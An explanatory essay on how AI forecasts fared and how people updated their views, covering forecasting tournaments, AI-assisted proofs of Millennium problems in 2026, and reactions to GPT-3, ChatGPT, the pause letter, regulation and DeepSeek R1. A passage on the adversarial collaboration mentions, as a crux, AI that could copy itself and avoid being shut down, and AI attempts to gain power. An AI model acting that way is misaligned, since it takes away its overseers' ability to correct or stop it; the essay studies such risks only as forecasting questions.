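The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks. They underestimated Cybench partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. Their largest error was on revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did.

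Respondents overestimated two things, the SWE-bench Verified score (by seven points) and public alarm. Some predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, because they expected job losses and safety worries to spread. The people who best predicted AI's progress still expected it to change public priorities more than it did.

An earlier AI progress tournament on Metaculus went even worse. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, examined it and found that the site's forecasts only narrowly beat chance, and found no clear pattern behind the biggest misses.

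### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked the panel how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

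Two of the problems were solved the next year. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Kakaes, *Transformation*). OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

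Forecasters had been moving towards this result, but far too slowly. In November 2025 a small group on Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a Metaculus question on which the expected date was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many users leave old forecasts in place, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had stated that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week before. A small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, came closer than most. In February 2026 it gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI working together, but 75% to no proof.

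These misses may barely show in the scores. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this wait. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that nobody had claimed either new prize by early December 2026. Mayland will probably earn a good score for 2027, and so could a forecaster who thought AI was nowhere near solving such a problem, even though the events of 2026 proved that forecaster wrong.

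Two LEAP panelists who both gave 10% for 2030 should now update by very different amounts, depending on the reasons they gave with their forecasts. Some panelists gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and the proofs give them no reason to change their view of AI. Others argued that language models would need an entirely new design to do such creative work, and the proofs are strong evidence against that belief.

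Some people did update quickly on closely related questions. Mowshowitz cites a prediction market on whether anyone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Its price rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. That multiplies the odds by more than 19, which would make sense if the week's news were more than 19 times as likely when a solution is near as when it is not. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction but thinks the earlier 5% was too low.

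### Four months of argument

The XPT's organizers also wanted to know whether informed people could persuade each other. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of the arguments and could revise its forecasts.

The organizers paid for accuracy on short-run questions. They could not wait until 2100 to do the same for long-run questions, so on those they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates that both groups agreed on.

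At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer risked an embarrassing result. In support of the second explanation, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other participants were.

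The first of these observations is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks that AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's views is harder to explain that way, but people can misjudge their colleagues' views without misjudging the evidence on AI.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the lack of movement is that people who had thought about AI risk for years had probably already heard the main arguments and taken them into account. This explanation fits superforecasters new to the subject less well, because many of the arguments should have been new to them.

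The tournament's format did not help people persuade one another. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement recalled writing to anonymous usernames in comment threads, sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply. One wanted calls to discuss the assumptions behind people's forecasts. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the tournament lost many of the people who might have persuaded others.

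### Why accuracy did not settle the argument

The resolved questions did not show which side deserved more trust. For every long-run risk the institute examined, the correlation between people's forecasts of that risk and their short-run accuracy was close to zero. If the people who forecast 2024 and 2025 best had shared a view of the long-run risk, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards it.

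The main reason is that people who disagreed about extinction largely agreed about the near future. One commentator on the announcement noted that the participants most and least worried about AI had given similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If a worried forecaster and a sceptical one both gave Olympiad gold a 5% chance, the gold medal surprised both equally and was no evidence about which was right about extinction.

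The test was also weak. It had only 38 questions, many about bioweapons, nuclear weapons or renewable energy, and the most and least accurate groups differed little in skill, so a modest link could exist without showing up in the data. The institute says only that short-run accuracy has provided limited evidence so far about whose long-run estimates to trust. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

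The long-run estimates may be rough. In the institute's separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody has measured how much smaller it is.

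The missed forecasts still matter for estimates of risk. When the XPT asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match human abilities by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, to about 1%. A superforecaster who now expects such AI sooner should therefore worry more about extinction. But even if the median superforecaster were certain that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate would still be below the experts' 3%, because the two groups also disagree about what powerful AI would do.

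The AI Digest survey shows a similar pattern over a shorter period. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains that people can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long AI timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter, a doubt that high scores cannot remove.

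### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

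Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
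| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. The concerned group lowered its median risk estimate, but many participants did not attribute this to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three said it was because the release of GPT-4 had led policymakers and the public to start paying attention to AI risk.

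The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which dominate the public debate, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

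The institute gives an example of a relatively informative question for each side. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives a different event a 20% chance. His estimate would rise to about 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. The two sides' most informative questions usually differed in this way. Those for concerned participants were about research on controlling AI, while those for sceptics were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

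Even a shared crux need not bring people together. Suppose both sides are waiting to see whether testers find dangerous abilities:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 25% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

In this invented case, if testers find the abilities, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27. If several years pass and testers do not find them, the gap shrinks to 17.

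The institute traced much of the disagreement to participants' general outlooks. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that extinctions often follow the arrival of a more intelligent species. Neither view is a forecast for 2030, so no event before then will test it directly.

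The failure to agree on probabilities mattered less for policy than it might seem. One participant thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Neither example involved a law or regulation, but both suggest that people with very different estimates can share a priority.

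### Seven ways to explain a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of the XPT's organizers, had earlier studied how experts in politics and economics respond when their forecasts fail. In research described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked them before some forecasts were resolved how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. He used the ratio of the two probabilities to calculate how much each outcome should change their confidence in their own view. Experts whose forecasts came true changed their confidence by about the right amount. Those whose forecasts failed changed it much less than they should have, and defended themselves with arguments that Tetlock grouped into seven belief-system defences.

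Any of the seven explanations can be correct. Tetlock was suspicious of them because experts rarely used them after a success, and hardly anyone who had been right said they had been lucky.

One defence of a missed forecast is that its conditions were never met. If no disaster comes, someone who predicted one unless governments acted can say that governments did act. A sceptic who predicted that AI would not solve a great mathematical problem by itself can point out that Alpöge guided Claude. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about the Millennium problems, includes this condition. Its forecasters can therefore fairly use this defence, but someone who first adds the word "independently" in December 2026 cannot.

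Another explanation is that an outside shock upset a sound forecast. The XPT's participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment. A superforecaster could say that nobody could have allowed for that. But any forecast of AI progress has to account for how much companies will spend, and the jump to 50.3% on MATH became public in the tournament's first weeks.

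Experts also defend missed forecasts by saying they were almost right. In 2025 the systems that reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad scored 35 points, exactly the minimum, so the doubters would have been right for another year if the systems had lost one point. But a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by a single point in 2024. Doubters cannot consistently count the narrow success of 2025 in their favor while ignoring the near miss of 2024.

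The timing defence is probably the most tempting one in debates over AI, because many forecasts are dates. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that his company might be about 18 months from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 20 months later, so Hassabis was wrong about the company but nearly right about the date. A forecaster who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 can claim to have been wrong only about the timing. That claim supports the belief that AI would eventually find a proof, but it is a poor defence of a policy that relied on having nine more years.

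Others conclude that AI is too unpredictable to forecast. The AI Digest results support this for revenue but count against it for benchmarks, where the median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, already considered AI too unpredictable to forecast before these events, and they designed their policies around that view. A forecaster who gave a confident 2% and decides afterwards that AI is unpredictable should have given a less extreme number.

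An expert whose forecast failed can also say that it was the right mistake to make. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it later reported no strong evidence of any. Defenders could argue that too much caution was better than too little. That argument justifies the delay if OpenAI thought misuse was unlikely but could do serious harm. It doesn't justify a claim that widespread misuse was probable, because how harmful misuse would be doesn't affect how likely it is.

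The last defence is that an improbable event happened. Events with a 2.3% chance do occur, and it would take a longer record than one Olympiad medal to prove that the superforecasters were wrong to give it that number. They gave an average of 9.7% to the four AI outcomes in the XPT, and all four happened. The same rapid progress lay behind all four, so they were not independent misses, and other unlikely events in the tournament did not happen. A fair check would take every event to which the superforecasters gave about 10%, including those forgotten because they never occurred, and see whether about one in ten happened.

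## Reactions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Tetlock could measure how far experts' confidence should have moved because he had asked for their probabilities beforehand. Almost nobody collected such probabilities before the release of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. The record is mainly essays, open letters and interviews, which show what people argued after a release but are weak evidence of whether it changed their minds.

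Editors and commentators decided whose reactions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT entered the public record. Journalists also look for dramatic conversions. If a hundred experts each had a 5% chance of reversing their view of AI after ChatGPT, about five would do so, and readers would mostly hear about those five. Many statements also had a practical aim, such as pressing a government to act. Unlike the experiments, these reactions have no comparison group. The best substitute is to compare each person's reaction with what they had published earlier, and to check whether they had said in advance what would change their mind.

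### First impressions from philosophers

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than 100 times the size. That July nine philosophers gave their first impressions on the website Daily Nous, in *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020).

David Chalmers, who studies the mind at New York University, came closest to reporting a change of forecast. He saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3 and a possible "mindless path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He thought AGI was probably still decades away, but that the timelines were shortening. He also asked whether anyone should build such systems, given their biases and the risk to jobs, but he set the question aside to discuss consciousness and understanding and drew no conclusion about policy.

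Justin Khoo argued that governments should regulate, and perhaps even ban, armies of bots that disrupt online debate, a proposal that did not depend on a forecast. In his view, free speech protects people who are communicating thoughts, which bots do not have. He answered the objection that a bot is only a megaphone for its user by arguing that free speech exists to keep public debate working, and that bots can wreck it. He accepted that the same reasoning would justify limits on spending to spread political views. GPT-3 made the problem more pressing, but a reader who rejected limits on political spending would have had the same reason to reject Khoo's argument before and after the model's release.

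Annette Zimmermann, who edited the collection, called GPT-3 "shockingly good" but also predictably bad, because it reproduced the prejudices in its training text. OpenAI's tests had found that the model tended to describe women with words such as "bubbly" and "naughty". Citing her earlier work, she argued that technical fixes alone cannot cure structural injustice and that even a perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust world. If so, no improvement in the models could be evidence against her view, and their flaws were not evidence for it. Evidence could, however, test her further suggestion that a powerful language model might "supercharge" inequality.

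The contributors wrote at short notice and drew on their own fields, which encouraged each of them to see GPT-3 as an example of something they already studied. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, said she would be excited to see philosophers predict what models like GPT-3 could and could not do, especially on simple reasoning tasks. Readers could have compared such predictions with the next models to see whose views ought to change.

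### An enthusiast who had been a sceptic

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, did describe a change of mind. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in 2020, Gwern recalls being highly sceptical around 2004 of the idea that simple neural networks become more and more intelligent as people train larger ones on more data with more computing power. Even shortly before GPT-3, Gwern suspected that the gains from size were starting to taper off. GPT-3 showed no such slowdown, and Gwern concluded of the idea's early supporters that "I was wrong and they were right."

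In an essay, Gwern accused AI researchers of failing to learn from predictions that had gone wrong. Gwern argued that they would make the same reassuring public statements whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false, so those statements gave the public no evidence about it (in Bayesian terms, a likelihood ratio of 1). Gwern asked anyone still certain that AGI was far off whether they had predicted GPT-3's abilities in writing, and what specific task or number would change their minds.

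The essay forecast that, if the trend held, a model trained with up to 1,000 times as much computing would cut a standard measure of error in predicting text from about 1.73 to 1.24, though Gwern did not know what new abilities that would bring. Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and proposed watching whether companies outside a small group began to build models of this size. Five months after GPT-3, none had come close. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up. By 2023 many people were complaining of the kind of race Gwern had thought unlikely. A reader who accepted both the hypothesis and the forecast about a race would have been prepared for ChatGPT's abilities but not for the political fight over them.

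An online post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, took the other side of the argument. It predicted that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning, where their progress would amount to little. The forecast about reasoning failed. Language models reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and AI helped to settle two Millennium problems in 2026. The post's defenders could point out that it was only about size, and that companies had by then added other kinds of training. That is a fair defense for anyone who made this distinction at the time, but it would not have helped a policymaker who relied on the post to predict what AI would be able to do.

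### Critics of GPT-3

In February 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that GPT-2's knowledge was spotty and never reliable. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), for which they gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation the person is dead. In another, the continuation has a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis wrote that the earlier critique had foreshadowed all these failures and that "too little has changed."

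The way they chose their questions weakens that conclusion. By their own account, they designed the questions to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. If a tester collects failures until he has six, he needs 7.5 attempts on average when the model fails 80% of such questions, and 30 when it fails 20%. He ends up with six failures either way, so the failures by themselves don't show how good the model is. The number of attempts would have been far more informative. One of their questions, about clothes left at a dry cleaner's, was better evidence because Marcus had already put it to GPT-2, and GPT-3 failed it too.

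Marcus and Davis conceded that a longer prompt could get GPT-3 to answer the juice question correctly, but objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. Refuting them would therefore take a model with a very low error rate across many wordings, not just one that answers every question in their article correctly. They did not say how low, so both sides could claim that later models supported them.

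*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied an existing argument to the debate over the size of language models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both linguists, had argued that language pairs form with meaning, while a model trained on text has access only to the form. On this view, a model of any size can only string words together according to how likely they are to occur together, like a parrot, and a high score on a test of understanding shows a flaw in the test. The paper cited experiments in which researchers removed superficial clues from test questions to show how models had relied on them. A model that kept its scores without the clues would undercut that part of the case, but the argument from form and meaning isn't open to evidence in this way, because it applies to every model trained only on text.

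Bender and colleagues based their policy recommendations on concerns about harm. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what an average person causes in a year. They also worried about prejudice in the training data and about fluent text for which nobody is accountable. They asked researchers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, to document their data, and to imagine how a project might fail before starting it. These concerns don't depend on models being weak, and a better model that more people use would make unaccountable text a bigger problem. Bender and colleagues could therefore be wrong about what language models would achieve and still have no reason to change their recommendations.

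### The pause letter

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It cited the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute had helped draw up in 2017 and which already called for careful planning of advanced AI. The institute saw GPT-4 as a reason to apply this existing principle immediately.

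The letter also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that outside review and limits on the growth of computing might become important "at some point". The institute answered that the point had come. OpenAI's statement was something like an advance commitment to change its policy, but it named no test score or amount of computing, so OpenAI could still disagree that the point had come.

Marcus signed, and The Decoder lists him alongside Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned for years about AI that escapes human control. Marcus still thought language models were unreliable, but people can want to slow down an unreliable technology used by millions as much as an overpowering one. The signatures alone don't show that he and Russell feared different things.

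Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 37 of the signatories and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that many were not mainly worried about human extinction. Some had signed to give companies an excuse to slow down, others to hurry regulators or get the public's attention.

Three days after the letter appeared online, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. They rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype that distracts from exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and that hold companies accountable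 for what their products generate. GPT-4 had not changed their view of the technology or their main demands, and they saw the letter as an example of the misplaced awe they had warned about.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) gave a similar warning in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He accepted that ChatGPT had "stunned even experts" but described AI as the latest stage in a decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data. He feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push governments into extreme export controls, or into model-training licences that small companies could not obtain. He thought progress might slow as data ran short and costs rose, and he noted that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

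That last observation is out of date. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune. This should lower O'Shaughnessy's confidence that AI will struggle with unfamiliar situations, though it has little bearing on whether licences would shut out small companies. He conceded that evidence of superintelligence might emerge one day and said policy should wait until then, but he did not describe what that evidence would look like.

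### Two pioneers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both publicly revised their forecasts in 2023:

| | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast of human-level AI | 30 to 50 years or longer | Decades, or even centuries |
| Forecast in 2023 | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | A few years to a couple of decades |
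| Pause letter | Did not sign | Signed |

In 2020, Hinton reacted to GPT-3 with a joke, which Gwern quotes, that the answer to life, the universe and everything was just 4.398 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). That number is 2 to the 42nd power. In May 2023 he left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had long assumed artificial networks were a poor imitation of the brain and would improve as they came to resemble it. But GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain and knew far more than any one person, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better than ours. Digital systems can also run as thousands of copies that learn separately and immediately share what they learn, which people cannot do. Hinton had known for decades that networks can be copied, but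 the new models led him to think it mattered more.

Geoffrey Hinton's beliefs about AI's abilities and their consequences shifted sharply, but he did not support a pause because he doubted it could work. He said it might be sensible to stop developing AI systems if one took the danger seriously, but that it was naive to expect this, since China would take the lead if America stopped. He did support other measures. In October 2023 he and Bengio joined other researchers in urging companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2024 both backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models.

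Bengio gave the clearest account of revising a policy view because of a new forecast. He wrote in April 2023 that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his opinion. But he already favored regulation, having supported the Asilomar principles and a ban on autonomous weapons. The surprise made him want stricter rules sooner and for a different danger.

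He also wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but had not taken them seriously, partly because people want to feel good about their own work. Few people describe their own motivated reasoning so openly. His change of mind is also more credible because it went against his interests, as Hinton's did.

LeCun had similar expertise and saw the same models, but he continued to argue that language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI and that fears of a takeover were misplaced. Comparing the three is not a controlled experiment, because they differed in much besides their reading of ChatGPT, including LeCun's job at Meta, which was releasing its own models openly. Still, their disagreement shows that even people who had built the technology could draw opposite conclusions from it.

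### Rules that moved, and companies that moved back

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a law that changed. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT could write a job advertisement, a poem or a piece of software, so it fitted no single category. This directly challenged the draft's assumption that a system has an intended purpose, which may be why ChatGPT had more effect here than in debates about distant risks.

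ChatGPT was only one cause of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. National governments had been discussing such systems for about a year when it appeared, and on 6 December 2022, six days after its release, they adopted a position that covered them. When the pause letter came out in March 2023, GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that European lawmakers were already negotiating sweeping rules. That June the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead, but negotiators reached a compromise in December. It partly satisfied both the critics of talk about "digital minds", who wanted transparency, and the people who feared such minds and wanted testing. All makers of general-purpose models must document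 them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for serious risks and report incidents.

The British government shifted its emphasis faster. On the day the pause letter made headlines, it published a plan that, GBH reports, promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". Within six months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was talking about superintelligent AI and preparing an international summit on AI safety, but he was still reluctant to legislate.

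Several companies moved towards regulation and then away from it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organization that wants tighter control of the technology industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United States Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed the California bill SB 1047. Anthropic first criticized the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic said it was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

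OpenAI defended its opposition to SB 1047 by arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, not individual states. This is consistent with Altman's testimony, which was to Congress. He had also told senators that his proposed licences were meant for future models, but this does not explain the opposition, because the bill was aimed at a narrow class of very large models. No AI release between his testimony and OpenAI's opposition had obviously made the technology safer or weakened the case for rules. The AI Now Institute attributes the change to a shift in political power towards deregulation. That explanation fits the timing of later moves better, because the bill's fate was decided before the November 2024 election.

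President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, the European Commission abandoned a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Neither decision followed a discovery that AI was less capable than people had thought in 2023. The US government changed its AI policy again in 2026.

### Was there a fire alarm?

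In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who had spent years warning about AGI, predicted that no event would ever bring about general agreement that it was near. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

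He expected signs of AGI to be like the smoke, always open to argument. One reason is that people draw two lessons from each success. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had progressed, but also that chess needs less intelligence than they had thought. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a later guide to the idea, lists chess, Go, the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation), art and driving as milestones that people had proposed as alarms and that passed without wide agreement that AGI was close.

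Yudkowsky also listed three signs that leading scientists had said would convince them. They would need to see how to build AGI with their current tools, to stop finding their own work difficult, or to be deeply impressed by how smart an AI seemed, for example in conversation. The first two had not happened by 2023. ChatGPT came close to the third, and for some people it was enough. Bengio described GPT-4 as a system that passes the Turing test. But a reader of Yudkowsky's essay who found ChatGPT pretty smart in conversation asked whether it was already an AGI or his perception was wrong. Bender and colleagues had warned in 2021 that people see meaning in fluent text where there is none, so they already considered the sign that convinced Bengio an illusion.

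The record up to 2023 supports Yudkowsky's view that surprising AI developments don't bring people into agreement. The same models led Hinton to shorten his timeline by decades and LeCun to call language models a dead end. AI researchers' median forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier but was still more than two decades away.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about how long people would be embarrassed to say that AGI was near. He had written that it might become acceptable to say AGI was 10 years off only when the signs were blatant, very shortly before the end. In 2023 Hinton gave a range that began at five years, and presidents, prime ministers and members of the United Nations Security Council discussed superintelligence in public. Polls found that the public had also become more worried. Some signatories of the pause letter had hoped to give nervous companies an acceptable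 reason to slow down, which is close to what Yudkowsky says an alarm does. The letter did more to help people speak openly than to change what companies did, since no leading company announced a six-month pause.

Some readers had also concluded from the essay that governments would do little until it was too late, and later said they had been wrong. Europe's rules for general-purpose models, Biden's order and the British summit all came within 13 months of ChatGPT, without any consensus that AGI was near. Politicians needed only to believe that enough voters and experts were worried. But a response driven by worry can fade when attention moves elsewhere, as much of the American one did by early 2025, while the models keep improving.

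Yudkowsky's policy view did not change. He declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He had treated AGI as an emergency before GPT-3 existed, so ChatGPT gave him little new reason for alarm.

His essay also offers a test for confident forecasts. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. They suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or more on a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas. Within months, a new method reached about 70% on the puzzles. The forecast still held, but the person who made it had a reason to be less confident about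 the next one, and could not claim afterwards that everyone had expected the result.

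## Reactions to DeepSeek R1 in the debate over chip export controls

Most reactions to DeepSeek's R1 concerned one existing policy, the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, whereas reactions to ChatGPT covered topics from copied data to human extinction. Many of the people who reacted to R1 had already taken a side on the chip limits, and they argued largely from facts that others could look up. This makes it easier to see what each interpretation of the news depended on and whether it was sound.

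### The model, its cost and its chips

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compared the two models:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
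| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was much worse at recalling facts.

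On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value. Investors were reacting mainly to a figure of $5.6 million, which many people took to be the cost of R1. It was the cost of training V3, the base model that DeepSeek had released in late December and then turned into R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went to the final pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. A later version of the R1 paper put the extra training that produced R1 at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000.

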